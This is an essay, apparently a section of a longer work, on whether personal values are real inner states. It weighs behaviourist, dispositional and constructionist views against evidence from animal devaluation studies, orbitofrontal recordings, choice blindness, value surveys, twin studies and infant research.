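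Peirce's position is harder to reconcile with realism. He held that people cannot think without signs and have no power of introspection, so they know their own minds only by forming hypotheses from outward facts. Halton criticises Morris for forgetting this and treating the users of signs as if they were not signs themselves. On Peirce's view, "I value honesty" is the nurse's hypothesis about herself. She may reach it in an instant, but it rests on facts such as what she has done and how people have responded to her, and further facts could overturn it. One of Peirce's arguments was that children can think long before they develop a notion of themselves. This is good evidence that self-knowledge takes time to learn, but weaker evidence that adults always work from outward facts, because the nurse seems to know that she is uneasy without watching what she does.

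The theories do disagree about where values come from. If decency begins as a sign between people, a child whom nobody reproached, praised or guided by example should grow up without it, though she might still feel sympathy when someone cried. Schwartz traces values partly to biological needs, so he could expect some of them to develop anyway. Raising a child that way to find out would be unethical, and cases of severe neglect do not settle the question, because neglected children lack much more than reproach, praise and example.

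## Whether explaining action requires inner values

How a child acquires a sense of decency is a separate question from whether explaining her actions as an adult requires mentioning that sense. Skinner thought her situation and history would be enough to explain them, and realists disagree. Both sides accept that experience changes something in her body, so evidence of such a change would not settle their disagreement.

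Realist and reinforcement accounts make different predictions when an outcome loses its worth but nobody has yet punished the act that produces it. If reinforcement only strengthens an act, the act should continue at the old rate until new consequences weaken it. If a stored representation of the outcome helps to cause the act, the act should become less frequent straight away. Realists also predict that changing the inner state directly, for example by electrically stimulating the brain, will change choices, and that reminding people of a value they hold will change their conduct.

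Ryle and Dennett make no claim about what produces a pattern of conduct, so most experimental results would be compatible with their views. Dennett, for example, would expect an animal to stop working for something it no longer wants, whatever goes on inside it. Brandom attributes commitments to creatures that can ask one another for reasons, so on his view we would learn little about honesty from experiments on rats.

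### Latent learning

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik put hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. On day 12, after finding food only once, the third group did as well as the rats that had found it every day, according to the textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* (Macmillan). Tolman called learning that does not show in behaviour "latent learning". Ormrod (2008) says such results cast doubt on the law of effect, Edward Thorndike's principle that rewards strengthen the behaviour they follow.

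A behaviourist can reply that the unfed rats had some reinforcement, since they could explore and the experimenter took them out of the maze at the end. That may explain how they learned the route, but it doesn't explain why they used it so little until there was food to reach. The better explanation is that they already had some representation of the maze. But this representation is more like a belief than a value, because it concerns where things are rather than what they are worth.

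### A food that made rats ill

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats also represent the worth of what they are working for. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever and gave one group the pellets together with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. A comparison group received the pellets and injections at separate times. When the lever was returned, pressing it no longer produced anything, and the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

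Both groups had earned pellets by pressing and both had been ill, but pressing had never made them ill. If training had only strengthened a tendency to press at the sight of the lever, the two groups should have pressed equally often. Instead, the rats in the first group seem to have combined two things they had learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. To do this, they needed some lasting representation of the pellets as the result of pressing.

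Skinner could answer that the groups did have different histories, since only one of them had become ill after eating pellets. A law relating a rat's whole history to its behaviour could therefore cover the result without mentioning anything inside the rat. This is true, but the law would have to specify how the illness and the training combine, and the obvious way to do that is to say that the training taught the rat what pressing produces. Psychologists can also use this representation to predict new results, so it is not an explanatory fiction.

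Another reply is that the nausea made everything connected with the pellets unpleasant, including the lever. This cannot explain every case, because researchers can also lower the worth of a food without making an animal ill. Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, let rats eat their fill of a food they had earned by pressing a lever or pulling a chain. Rats with damage to a brain area involved in taste had learned these actions normally. But in a test without food, the change in the food's worth affected their behaviour less than that of healthy rats. When the actions produced food again, the damaged rats adjusted as usual. They could apparently respond to a food's worth while eating it but had trouble remembering that worth, which is hard to describe without mentioning a stored state.

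*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that rats trained to press for pellets when hungry pressed less when no longer hungry only if they had eaten the pellets while not hungry before the test. They had to learn from experience that pellets are worth less to them when they are full. So the value a rat has stored for a food can be out of date, much as someone may still look forward to a dish she no longer enjoys.

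The size of this effect also depended on how long the rats had trained. After enough practice, rats often keep pressing for food that has lost its value. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, and it is much closer to what the law of effect predicts. A nurse who has checked every dose twice for twenty years might keep doing so for some time after she stops caring about accuracy.

### Neurons and juice

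If animals store the worth of outcomes, neuroscientists should be able to find where they do it. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains that a monkey values grape juice three times as highly as apple juice if it chooses one unit of grape over three units of apple half the time.

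The activity of 505 of the neurons (54%) varied with the type of offer. Fewer than 5% responded to where the juices appeared or how the monkey moved to choose one. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three kinds of neuron:

- offer value cells, which track how much one of the two juices on offer is worth;
- chosen value cells, which track the worth of whichever juice the monkey takes;
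- taste cells, which register only which juice it takes.

If a monkey values grape three times as much as apple, a chosen value cell would respond the same way to one unit of grape as to three units of apple.

Damage to this region affects choices, which suggests that its signals do more than accompany them. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a study by Camille and colleagues in which patients with such damage chose between combinations of foods. The patients chose A over B, B over C and then C over A more often than healthy people did. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, passed electric currents through the region in monkeys. A weak current raised the value of the offers and biased the monkeys' choices, while a strong one disrupted their choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values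 underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison between two offers without changing the value of either.

*Reward-specific satiety and motivation* (Rolls et al., 2025) connects these signals with the devaluation experiments. As an animal eats its fill of a food, neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex respond less and less to the taste, sight and smell of that food. The recordings date mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, but the paper adds a theory of how changes at the connections between neurons could produce the decline.

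### Choosing without computing value

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally computes value. They mean a quantity that measures the worth of anything on a single scale, which would let the brain compare juice with rest or money. They accept that animals have preferences and that the brain can work out values when it needs to.

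One of their objections is that a better juice also attracts more attention, causes more excitement and makes the animal act more vigorously. Any of these could produce activity in the region that rises with the juice's worth. The experiments with electric currents partly answer this by showing that the activity influences choice, but they do not show that it measures worth on a common scale.

The signals also seem to depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the monkey could have had a better one, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think such neurons register which option the animal prefers, and so reflect a comparison that has already taken place. The result also fits Padoa-Schioppa and Cai's reply, which is that neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust it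 to the range of values on offer. They add that in another experiment, neurons that tracked the value of apple juice did so in the same way whatever the other juice was.

Hayden and Niv propose a test that could help to decide whether neurons encode worth on a single scale. If they do, two signs that each predict 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce about the same activity as one sign that predicts 0.2 millilitres. If the neurons only identify which sign the animal is looking at, there is no reason to expect this. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had carried out the test.

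They also describe how an animal could learn to choose well without computing the value of each option. Suppose four actions bring one, two, three and three drops of juice. A learning program can strengthen any action that turns out better than expected and weaken any that turns out worse. It might end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would then always choose the third action, which is as good as any other, but would have no record that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

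People sometimes behave as if they had learned this way. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. Later they chose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second. They tended to pick the one from the second pair, which someone who had stored the worth of each option would not have done. Presumably they had learned to favour it over its original partner.

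But a set of strengths like 0, 0, 1 and 0 contains no information about juice. If an experimenter made the juice disgusting, the program would keep choosing the third action until it had experienced the new result. Practised rats behave like this, but Adams and Dickinson's rats did not. Animals therefore seem to have at least two ways of choosing, and only one of them needs a representation of what the outcome is worth. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?* that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose worth they have experienced directly. They suggest it may help animals predict outcomes, which would explain why this region matters when an animal has to work out a new worth from what it knows.

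### From juice to honesty

In an article from WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa says the circuit he studies in monkeys probably also helps people choose a career or a spouse. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai mention an imaging study of hypothetical moral choices, in which activity in the region varied with the number of lives at risk and the chance of a successful rescue. So the circuit may well have been active when the nurse decided what to tell the relative.

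Even so, a signal for the worth of saying "he will be fine" would reflect everything that counted for or against saying it, including kindness, tiredness and fear of a scene. The nurse's value of honesty would be at most one influence on that signal, not the signal itself. Two nurses could give the lie the same worth, one because she cares little about truth and the other because she cares a great deal about comfort.

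Honesty also covers many kinds of act. To act on it in a new case, the nurse has to recognise that a vague answer or a misleading leaflet can deceive people, and the juice experiments do not test this ability. A monkey also wants juice less after drinking plenty of it, whereas a nurse does not value honesty less after being truthful all morning. Finally, the signal would not distinguish valuing from wanting, since it would presumably be high for the unwilling addict's drug.

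### Whether people act on the values they report

Research on human conduct comes closer to studying values such as honesty, but researchers have less control over causes. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) report three studies of how closely each of the ten values in Schwartz's model correlates with everyday behaviour that expresses it.

| Relation to behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
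| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Benevolence, which covers honesty and helpfulness, is in the bottom row. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure may explain the difference. A hospital expects every nurse to help patients, so even nurses who care little about helping do it. Nobody expects people to go parachuting, so those who do probably like excitement. The suggestion is plausible and leaves room for benevolence as an inner state. But it also means that what other people reward and punish explains much benevolent behaviour without reference to the helper's values, much as Skinner would expect.

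Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, describe the relations that researchers usually find between values and behaviour as weak to moderate. If the correlation between a value and a behaviour is 0.3, for example, people in the upper half of the population for the value will also be in the upper half for the behaviour about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A relation of this size can still be dependable, and *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (2019) calls personal values reliable predictors of behaviour across situations.

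Lee and her colleagues found that the relation between a value and behaviour is stronger among people to whom the value matters more. An average over everyone therefore understates how well a strongly held value predicts behaviour. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues extended this finding over time in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, using samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults. Values that people rated as highly important correlated with their behaviour one and two years later, significantly more strongly than less important values did.

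A realist would predict this correlation between stated values and behaviour, and it counts against the idea that people invent their values from nothing each time someone asks. It does not show that the values caused the behaviour. Someone who has volunteered at a shelter for years may notice how often she helps, say on that basis that helping matters to her, and keep volunteering out of habit. Ryle would expect the same correlation if her answer simply described a disposition she already had. Skinner could say that other people's approval had shaped both her answer and her volunteering.

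### Reminding people of their values

To test whether values cause behaviour or only correlate with it, experimenters have to intervene. They cannot easily give people new values, but they can prompt people to think about a value and see whether their behaviour changes.

In studies published in 2002, Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland brought environmental values to people's minds. People then gave more weight to environmental considerations when choosing between products, but only if those values were already central to how they saw themselves. Gregory Maio and colleagues used a similar method in 2009 to test the oppositions in Schwartz's circle of values. People led to think about achievement did better at a puzzle and gave an experimenter less help, while thinking about benevolence had the opposite effects.

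Maio's results are hard to explain as people simply following a hint, since the word "achievement" doesn't imply that they should be less helpful. The results suggest that the oppositions in the circle can arise within a person as well as between people, which Schwartz's surveys alone could not establish. Verplanken and Holland's results suggest that a reminder works by activating something that some people have and others lack. However, other laboratories have failed to replicate several well-known experiments on priming, in which a brief cue is supposed to influence later behaviour. Both sets of results would be more convincing if they were replicated in large, preregistered studies.

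Hayes could also explain them without inner states. In his terms, the reminder is a motivative augmental, so it has no effect on people who don't already find environmental benefits reinforcing. This description is fair, but it also depends on a lasting difference between people that existed before the reminder. A realist who defines a value by what it does could call that difference a value.

### Where an inner value is not needed

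The experiments with rats refute the claim that inner states are irrelevant to explaining behaviour, at least for actions that have not become habits. To predict what an animal will do after a food has made it ill, we have to consider what it has learned about the results of its actions and how much those results are now worth to it. There is no good reason to think people lack such representations.

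It does not follow that a person has one inner state for each value she would name. Correlations and reminders cannot rule out Dennett's suggestion that many smaller processes together keep the nurse truthful, because such a collection could also last for years and respond to a reminder. Not every honest act needs a value behind it, either. Habit may be enough when she corrects a drug chart for the thousandth time. Her apology is more likely to need one, since she had probably not practised it and had to recognise for herself that she had lied to the relative.

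## Whether questionnaires find values or help to make them

Most of the evidence that people act on their values depends on what they say in questionnaires. If people work out their answers only when someone asks, the questions help to produce what researchers report as people's values. Psychologists call a preference formed this way a constructed preference.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

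In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. The bets in a pair had nearly the same expected value (the average result over many plays). The table shows one pair and one male student's answers.

| | Long shot | Safe bet |
|---|---|---|
| Possible win | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | 400 points (35 chances in 36) |
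| Possible loss | 150 points (25 chances in 36) | 100 points (1 chance in 36) |
| Expected value | 385 points | 386 points |
| Student's choice, asked three times | Never | Every time |
| His final selling price | 550 points | 400 points |

If the student had one ranking of the two bets, he should have asked more for the one he would rather play. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, Lichtenstein showed him how his answers could lose him points. He agreed that he would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet and sell the safe bet for 401. He would then have no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the trades. He laughed and saw the problem, but he resisted cutting the long shot's price to 399 "just to make myself look rational". He still said he would be happier playing the safe bet.

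In a larger experiment with imaginary bets, 127 of 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. They rated their preferences as fairly strong, and just as strong when their prices contradicted their choices, so they did not seem indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether careless mistakes could explain the reversals. Suppose that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, and sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. Let *a* be the proportion of cases in which students both chose the safe bet and priced it higher, and *d* the proportion in which they did both for the long shot. Let *b* be the proportion in which they chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and *c* the proportion with the opposite reversal. The model then implies:

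*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)]

The observed proportions were *a* = 0.085, *b* = 0.425, *c* = 0.031 and *d* = 0.459, which make the right-hand side about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of *p* fits.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the risk of losing. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly.

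A realist can accept this explanation and still believe in an underlying preference. The model assumes that slips are equally likely in either direction, so it does not rule out a student who really prefers the safe bet but consistently overprices bets with large prizes. The realist then has to explain why the choice reveals the true preference and the price does not, when the student stood by both. Reversals also persisted when 14 men played for real money after long instructions. Six always made the predicted reversal and five sometimes did. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the same researchers later reported reversals among casino customers.

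Value questionnaires also differ in what they ask people to do. Rokeach's respondents ranked values against one another, which is like choosing between bets, while Schwartz's rate them one at a time, which is more like putting a price on each bet. A nurse might rank honesty above kindness and still give kindness the higher rating. The experiments with bets do not show how often this happens with values, which people have had much longer to think about.

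### Defending answers they had not given

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden tested whether people recognise their own answers. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked them why they had chosen it.

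People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers also counted suspicions reported afterwards. Their explanations of choices they had not made were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real ones. Some reasons could only have come from the swapped photograph, such as liking dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, so some memory of it had survived. The researchers called the failure to notice "choice blindness".

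In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found the same effect with moral opinions, which most people care about more than which of two strangers is more attractive. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles and half rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted, and had to explain that view.

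Participants noticed 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting those they said only afterwards had seemed wrong. In all, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers read what participants had said, and agreed that 53% had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. People with extreme opinions noticed reversals more often, but still missed nearly a third of them. People who thought they had strong moral convictions were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

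Hall and colleagues consider saying that an attitude is not real if its holder will defend the opposite moments later. They are reluctant because this would mean that about half of Swedes had no articulated attitudes on the best-known moral issues of the day. That would be awkward for survey researchers, but this is no reason to think it false.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) studied what people believed after their survey answers had been altered. In the first experiment, 140 participants marked how far they agreed with policy statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their marks to the other side of the midpoint. Participants corrected 48.4% of these changes, most often when their opinions were both extreme and confident. The researchers asked about the same policies again a few minutes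 later and after about a week.

| What happened to the first answer | On the opposite side minutes later | On the opposite side a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Moved, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Moved, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not moved | 11% | 12% |

Attitudes shifted more among participants who had to give reasons for the false answer than among those who only read it out. A second experiment with 232 people confirmed the results. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) also studied changes in preference, using faces, but Strandberg and colleagues report that those changes had disappeared after a week.

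The experiment is good evidence that answering a question can change a person's opinion. But when the researchers didn't alter an answer, the person's answer a week later was on the same side of the midpoint in 88% of cases. People can't have been inventing a new answer each time, unless they invented it from the same materials.

### Chater's improvised mind

The psychologist Nick Chater, who has worked with the Lund researchers, accepts that people use the same materials. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no hidden depths of belief and desire to report. He compares them with characters in novels. Readers can discuss what Anna Karenina really wanted, but there is no fact about it beyond what Tolstoy wrote. On Chater's view, people invent their motives as they go along, so quickly that they seem to be looking inside themselves, and the nurse composed her answer when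 her colleague asked what mattered to her.

Chater uses precedent to explain why people are still fairly consistent. Each new thought draws on memories of earlier thoughts and actions, so a nurse who has called herself honest before will probably do so again. Strandberg and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since giving people a false precedent changed their later answers.

Chater's view is closer to realism than the phrase "no hidden depths" suggests. Like the values realists describe, memories of past answers are inside a person, last for years and help to cause what she says next. Unlike the realist, Chater denies that a separate state representing honesty as important lies behind these memories. Choice blindness experiments cannot easily settle whether such a state exists, because participants who rejected a false answer may have remembered where they put their mark. A better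 test would show people false answers months later, when they had forgotten the originals. If people with strong opinions still rejected the false answers, they must be relying on more than a memory of the questionnaire, though Chater could still point to other precedents in their lives.

### Answers that last for years

Researchers who follow people for longer find a good deal of stability. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed answers from 242 German peace activists and sympathisers between 1999 and 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. Participants rated ten values about every three and a half years, and the researchers combined these into the four broad groups on Schwartz's circle. Scores in consecutive surveys correlated between 0.48 and 0.69. With a correlation of 0.6, about 70% of the people in the upper half in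 one survey would be there again in the next.

A retest correlation shows whether people keep their positions relative to one another, not whether their values stay the same. The average conservation score in this group rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8, which could have happened without any change in people's relative positions. Smallenbroek and colleagues also found that about 45% of the variation in scores came from individuals answering differently at different times. Steady trends in individuals accounted for only about 3 to 5.5% of the variation. Most of the remaining variation within individuals must have been temporary change or measurement error, which is likely when a single word or phrase stands for each value.

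Adults' values do change. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year Dutch study, lists the causes Schwartz proposed: events such as war or economic crisis, physical decline, and life changes such as becoming a parent. Teenagers' values are also only moderately stable. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel report three-year correlations from 0.30 for independence of action to 0.56 for obeying rules.

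They also compared each teenager's whole set of priorities at different times and found an average correlation of 0.66. Part of this similarity arises because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so a teenager's priorities would also resemble a stranger's. For the part that was distinctive to each teenager, the correlation was 0.45.

*Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's reports of someone's values were as stable over three years as that person's own. This suggests that people have a pattern of values that others can see, and have not only learned to describe themselves in the same words. However, acquaintances may also just stick to their first impression.

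### What twins can add

Stable answers could come from stable surroundings. A nurse who keeps the same job and friends for ten years will go on meeting the same rewards and reproaches, as Skinner would point out. Researchers use twins to separate some of these influences. As *The genetic basis of music ability* explains, identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so a greater similarity between identical twins suggests a genetic influence. A simple estimate is:

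heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If identical twins' scores correlated at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.30, the estimated heritability would be 0.30. This would mean that genetic differences accounted for 30% of the variation in scores within that population, not that 30% of any one person's value came from genes. The estimate assumes that identical twins' upbringings are no more alike than fraternal twins', which critics doubt.

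*The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of young adults, reports a heritability of 0.53 for environmental concerns, compared with an average of 0.34 across all the traits in the study. Environmental concern is an attitude, but it is the study's nearest measure to a value and is close to Schwartz's universalism. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, note that earlier twin studies found some genetic influences common to values and personality. They used a score that combines many genetic variants linked to neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. The score's relation to people's values rose and fell smoothly around Schwartz's circle of values.

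These findings don't mean that people inherit honesty or security as values. A gene that makes someone anxious could make safety more rewarding to her, and she might then say that she values security. Twin studies also use questionnaires, so genes could affect the scores partly by affecting how people answer questions. *Missing compared to what?* describes a study in which researchers turned Australian twins' answers to fifty questions into a score for conservatism. The findings do count against the idea that answers depend only on wording and mood. If that were true, identical twins' answers should be no more alike than those of fraternal twins.

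### Whether both findings can be true

Suppose that every answer has a part that lasts and a part that the person improvises on the spot. If the lasting part accounts for a proportion *r* of the variation in a single answer, and the improvised parts are independent of one another, then the average of *k* such answers will correlate with a later average of *k* answers at:

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

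If single answers correlate at *r* = 0.3, 70% of the variation in each answer is improvised, yet the averages of two sets of ten answers would correlate at about 0.81. So someone could be unpredictable on each question and still have a stable score. This is the main reason psychologists ask several questions about each value.

The calculation depends on the improvised parts being independent, but Strandberg and colleagues showed that they sometimes are not. Participants who had argued for an answer they never gave tended to move towards it later. Some of the stability in people's scores may therefore come from repeating what they once made up, as Chater would expect.

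Hall and colleagues found that people were no better overall at noticing a reversed principle than a reversed opinion about a current issue. If general values were stable and people improvised only particular judgements, they should have noticed the reversed principles more readily. People also missed reversals of principles that directly compared two goods, such as the principle that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare.

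A better suggestion is that people have lasting concerns but often haven't settled which matter more. Someone who cares about both privacy and public safety can argue for or against surveillance, and may work out which matters more only when asked. The nurse may likewise have cared about honesty and kindness for years. If so, "I value honesty" would be accurate, but she might have decided that "honesty matters more to me than comfort" only as she said it. This fits the evidence reasonably well, but it remains a guess because no one in these experiments both measured participants' broad values and reversed their opinions.

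### What to measure

A realist treats a value as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that causes a person's answers to several questions. In the simplest model, each answer equals the value multiplied by a loading, plus an error. The loading measures how strongly the value affects that answer. If two answers have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 and share no other influence, they should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Researchers can check whether the correlations across a whole questionnaire fit this pattern.

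Researchers drop questions that do not fit the expected pattern of values. Smallenbroek and colleagues dropped a question about owning a house because the answers fell between conservation and self-enhancement. Some people may want a house for security and others for status. Another study, *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025), built reliable scores from Rokeach's questions for eight of Schwartz's ten values, but not for power or tradition. Researchers would conclude that the questions measured those two values badly, not that respondents lacked them. This makes sense if values exist apart from the questions. However, a good fit does not prove that a value causes the answers. The answers could also agree because people have learned to use a group of words in similar ways.

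A psychologist who follows Skinner would record how often someone tells the truth, in what situations and with what consequences, and then change the consequences to see how the behaviour changes. She would treat filling in a questionnaire as another behaviour to explain. A follower of Ryle or Dennett would also want a record of conduct, but would include feelings, remarks and questionnaire answers, because he would see them all as part of the pattern that makes up a value.

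On the practice view, the psychologist should study how people use evaluative words with one another, including whom the nurse calls honest, what she accepts as an excuse and what she is doing when she says she values honesty. Discursive psychologists already study recorded conversations in this way, though their transcripts are too detailed for them to study thousands of people.

### Three measures of the nurse

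Computers have made larger studies of language possible. Boyd and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, asked people to write about their values and their everyday behaviour, and used software to find groups of words that often occurred together. They concluded that what people wrote about their values was more closely related to their behaviour than their scores on Schwartz's questionnaire were. However, the information about behaviour also came from people's own writing, which gave the writing about values an advantage over the questionnaire. Researchers have since trained language models to recognise which of Schwartz's values a passage appeals to. A model can detect a concern for honesty in a sentence that never uses the word, but it may also misclassify a polite phrase as a conviction.

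Imagine that researchers use three methods on the nurse, with the invented results below.

| Method | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How much she resembles a person to whom telling the truth is important | "Very much like me" |
| Behavioural record | 1,000 occasions when she could have misled someone | Truthful on 905 of 910 ordinary occasions, but on only 45 of 90 with frightened relatives |
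| Text-based measure | A year of her emails and notes | Many references to comfort and families, few to honesty |

Each method has a weakness. She may want to look good on the questionnaire, she may be more careful when observed, and emails to families are expected to be comforting, whatever she cares about most.

A realist would treat the three results as imperfect signs of her values. He would look for further evidence and expect the methods to agree better as he removed their errors. If their agreement never improved, he would have to consider whether "honesty" refers to a single state.

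Skinner would say that different consequences have shaped what she ticks, writes and says to relatives, so there is no disagreement to resolve. Dennett would look for the one description that best covers all three results. Chater would say that she improvised an answer to each method, and that no hidden fact makes one answer the correct reading of her mind.

On the practice view, the nurse's lies to relatives can breach a standard she accepts without making her answer inaccurate, so part of the disagreement is not measurement error. Researchers who averaged the three results would not find out whether she would defend the 45 lies or apologise for them.

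Measures also disagree in real studies. In *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, young schoolchildren's scores for self-enhancement values fell from −0.38 to −0.79 over four rounds, while scores for achievement behaviour rose slightly, from −0.13 to −0.04. Self-enhancement includes power as well as achievement, so the two measures do not cover exactly the same thing. Still, the questionnaires alone would suggest that success was becoming less important to the children, which the record of their behaviour would not.

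## Whether language is necessary or sufficient for having values

Six-month-old babies understand hardly any words, so if they already have values, people do not need language to have them. Language models learn mostly from text and have never been hungry or had a childhood. If they have values, language may be enough, or nearly enough, to produce them.

### Infants who reach for a helper

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed infants of 6 and 10 months a wooden shape with eyes, which repeatedly failed to climb a hill. In some scenes a helper pushed the climber up, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants both characters, 14 of the 16 older infants and all 12 younger ones reached for the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed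 both to like the helper and to dislike the hinderer.

Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, offered a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and infants may have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. In reply, Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, reported that infants' preference for the helper depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, which bouncing alone would not explain.

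Other laboratories have struggled to find the preference. Hamlin gave Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone detailed advice on how to run the experiment for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. The largest test is *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by the ManyBabies network. Researchers in 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months, and 567 gave usable results. When the climber seemed to have a goal, 49.34% chose the helper. When a lifeless object took the climber's place, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

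If about half of the 567 infants saw each version, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The result therefore rules out a preference nearly as strong as the one reported in 2007, at least with this procedure, but not a slight one. A single reach may also be a poor measure of preference. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* lists five failures to replicate the preference, but reports that infants looked longer at helpers in a scene with a ball. The infants had more trouble with characters who, like the nurse and most other adults, sometimes helped and sometimes hindered.

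Even if the original finding had held up, it would have shown only that infants prefer helpers. A dog may prefer people who feed it without having any view about generosity. Kluckhohn's definition of a value requires some conception of what one ought to want, and an infant's reaching for a wooden shape is not evidence of such a conception.

### Adults who have lost language

Studies of people with brain damage give better evidence. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that language is mainly a tool for communicating and that people do not need it to think. They drew partly on research into aphasia, the loss of language through a stroke or other injury. Some people with severe aphasia can barely produce or understand a sentence, yet can still do arithmetic, solve logical puzzles, reason about causes and work out what another person believes.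 Brain scans of healthy people also support this view, since the areas that process language show little activity during such tasks.

Suppose the nurse has a stroke and can no longer use or understand the word "honesty". From her hospital bed, she sees a porter pocket another patient's change. She becomes upset and keeps pointing at his pocket until he gives the money back. She still seems to value honesty, even though she has lost the word for it.

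This example is invented, and the research on aphasia concerns reasoning more than values. But if people with aphasia can still work out what others believe, they have much of what they need to recognise a deception. The research therefore counts against the idea that a value exists only while its holder can take part in conversation.

It does not show that people could acquire such values without language, because adults with aphasia learned to speak before their injury. Defenders of the practice view can say that the nurse learned a public standard as a child and has kept it. Studying deaf people who grew up without access to a sign language would be a better test, although many invent gestures that work partly like a language.

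### What language adds to a preference

Rats, monkeys and perhaps infants prefer some things to others without words. A person who holds honesty as a general value can also recognise dishonesty in acts that look nothing alike, and she treats some of her own acts as failures even when they worked out well for her. She can say what she values and defend it when someone objects.

Only the last of these clearly requires language. Words help with the first, since a child who hears adults call both a false excuse and a rigged game "cheating" has a reason to look for what the two have in common. But research on aphasia suggests that an adult who has lost the words can still sort cases this way. She might also treat an act as a failure without words, for example by returning something she had hidden and looking ashamed.

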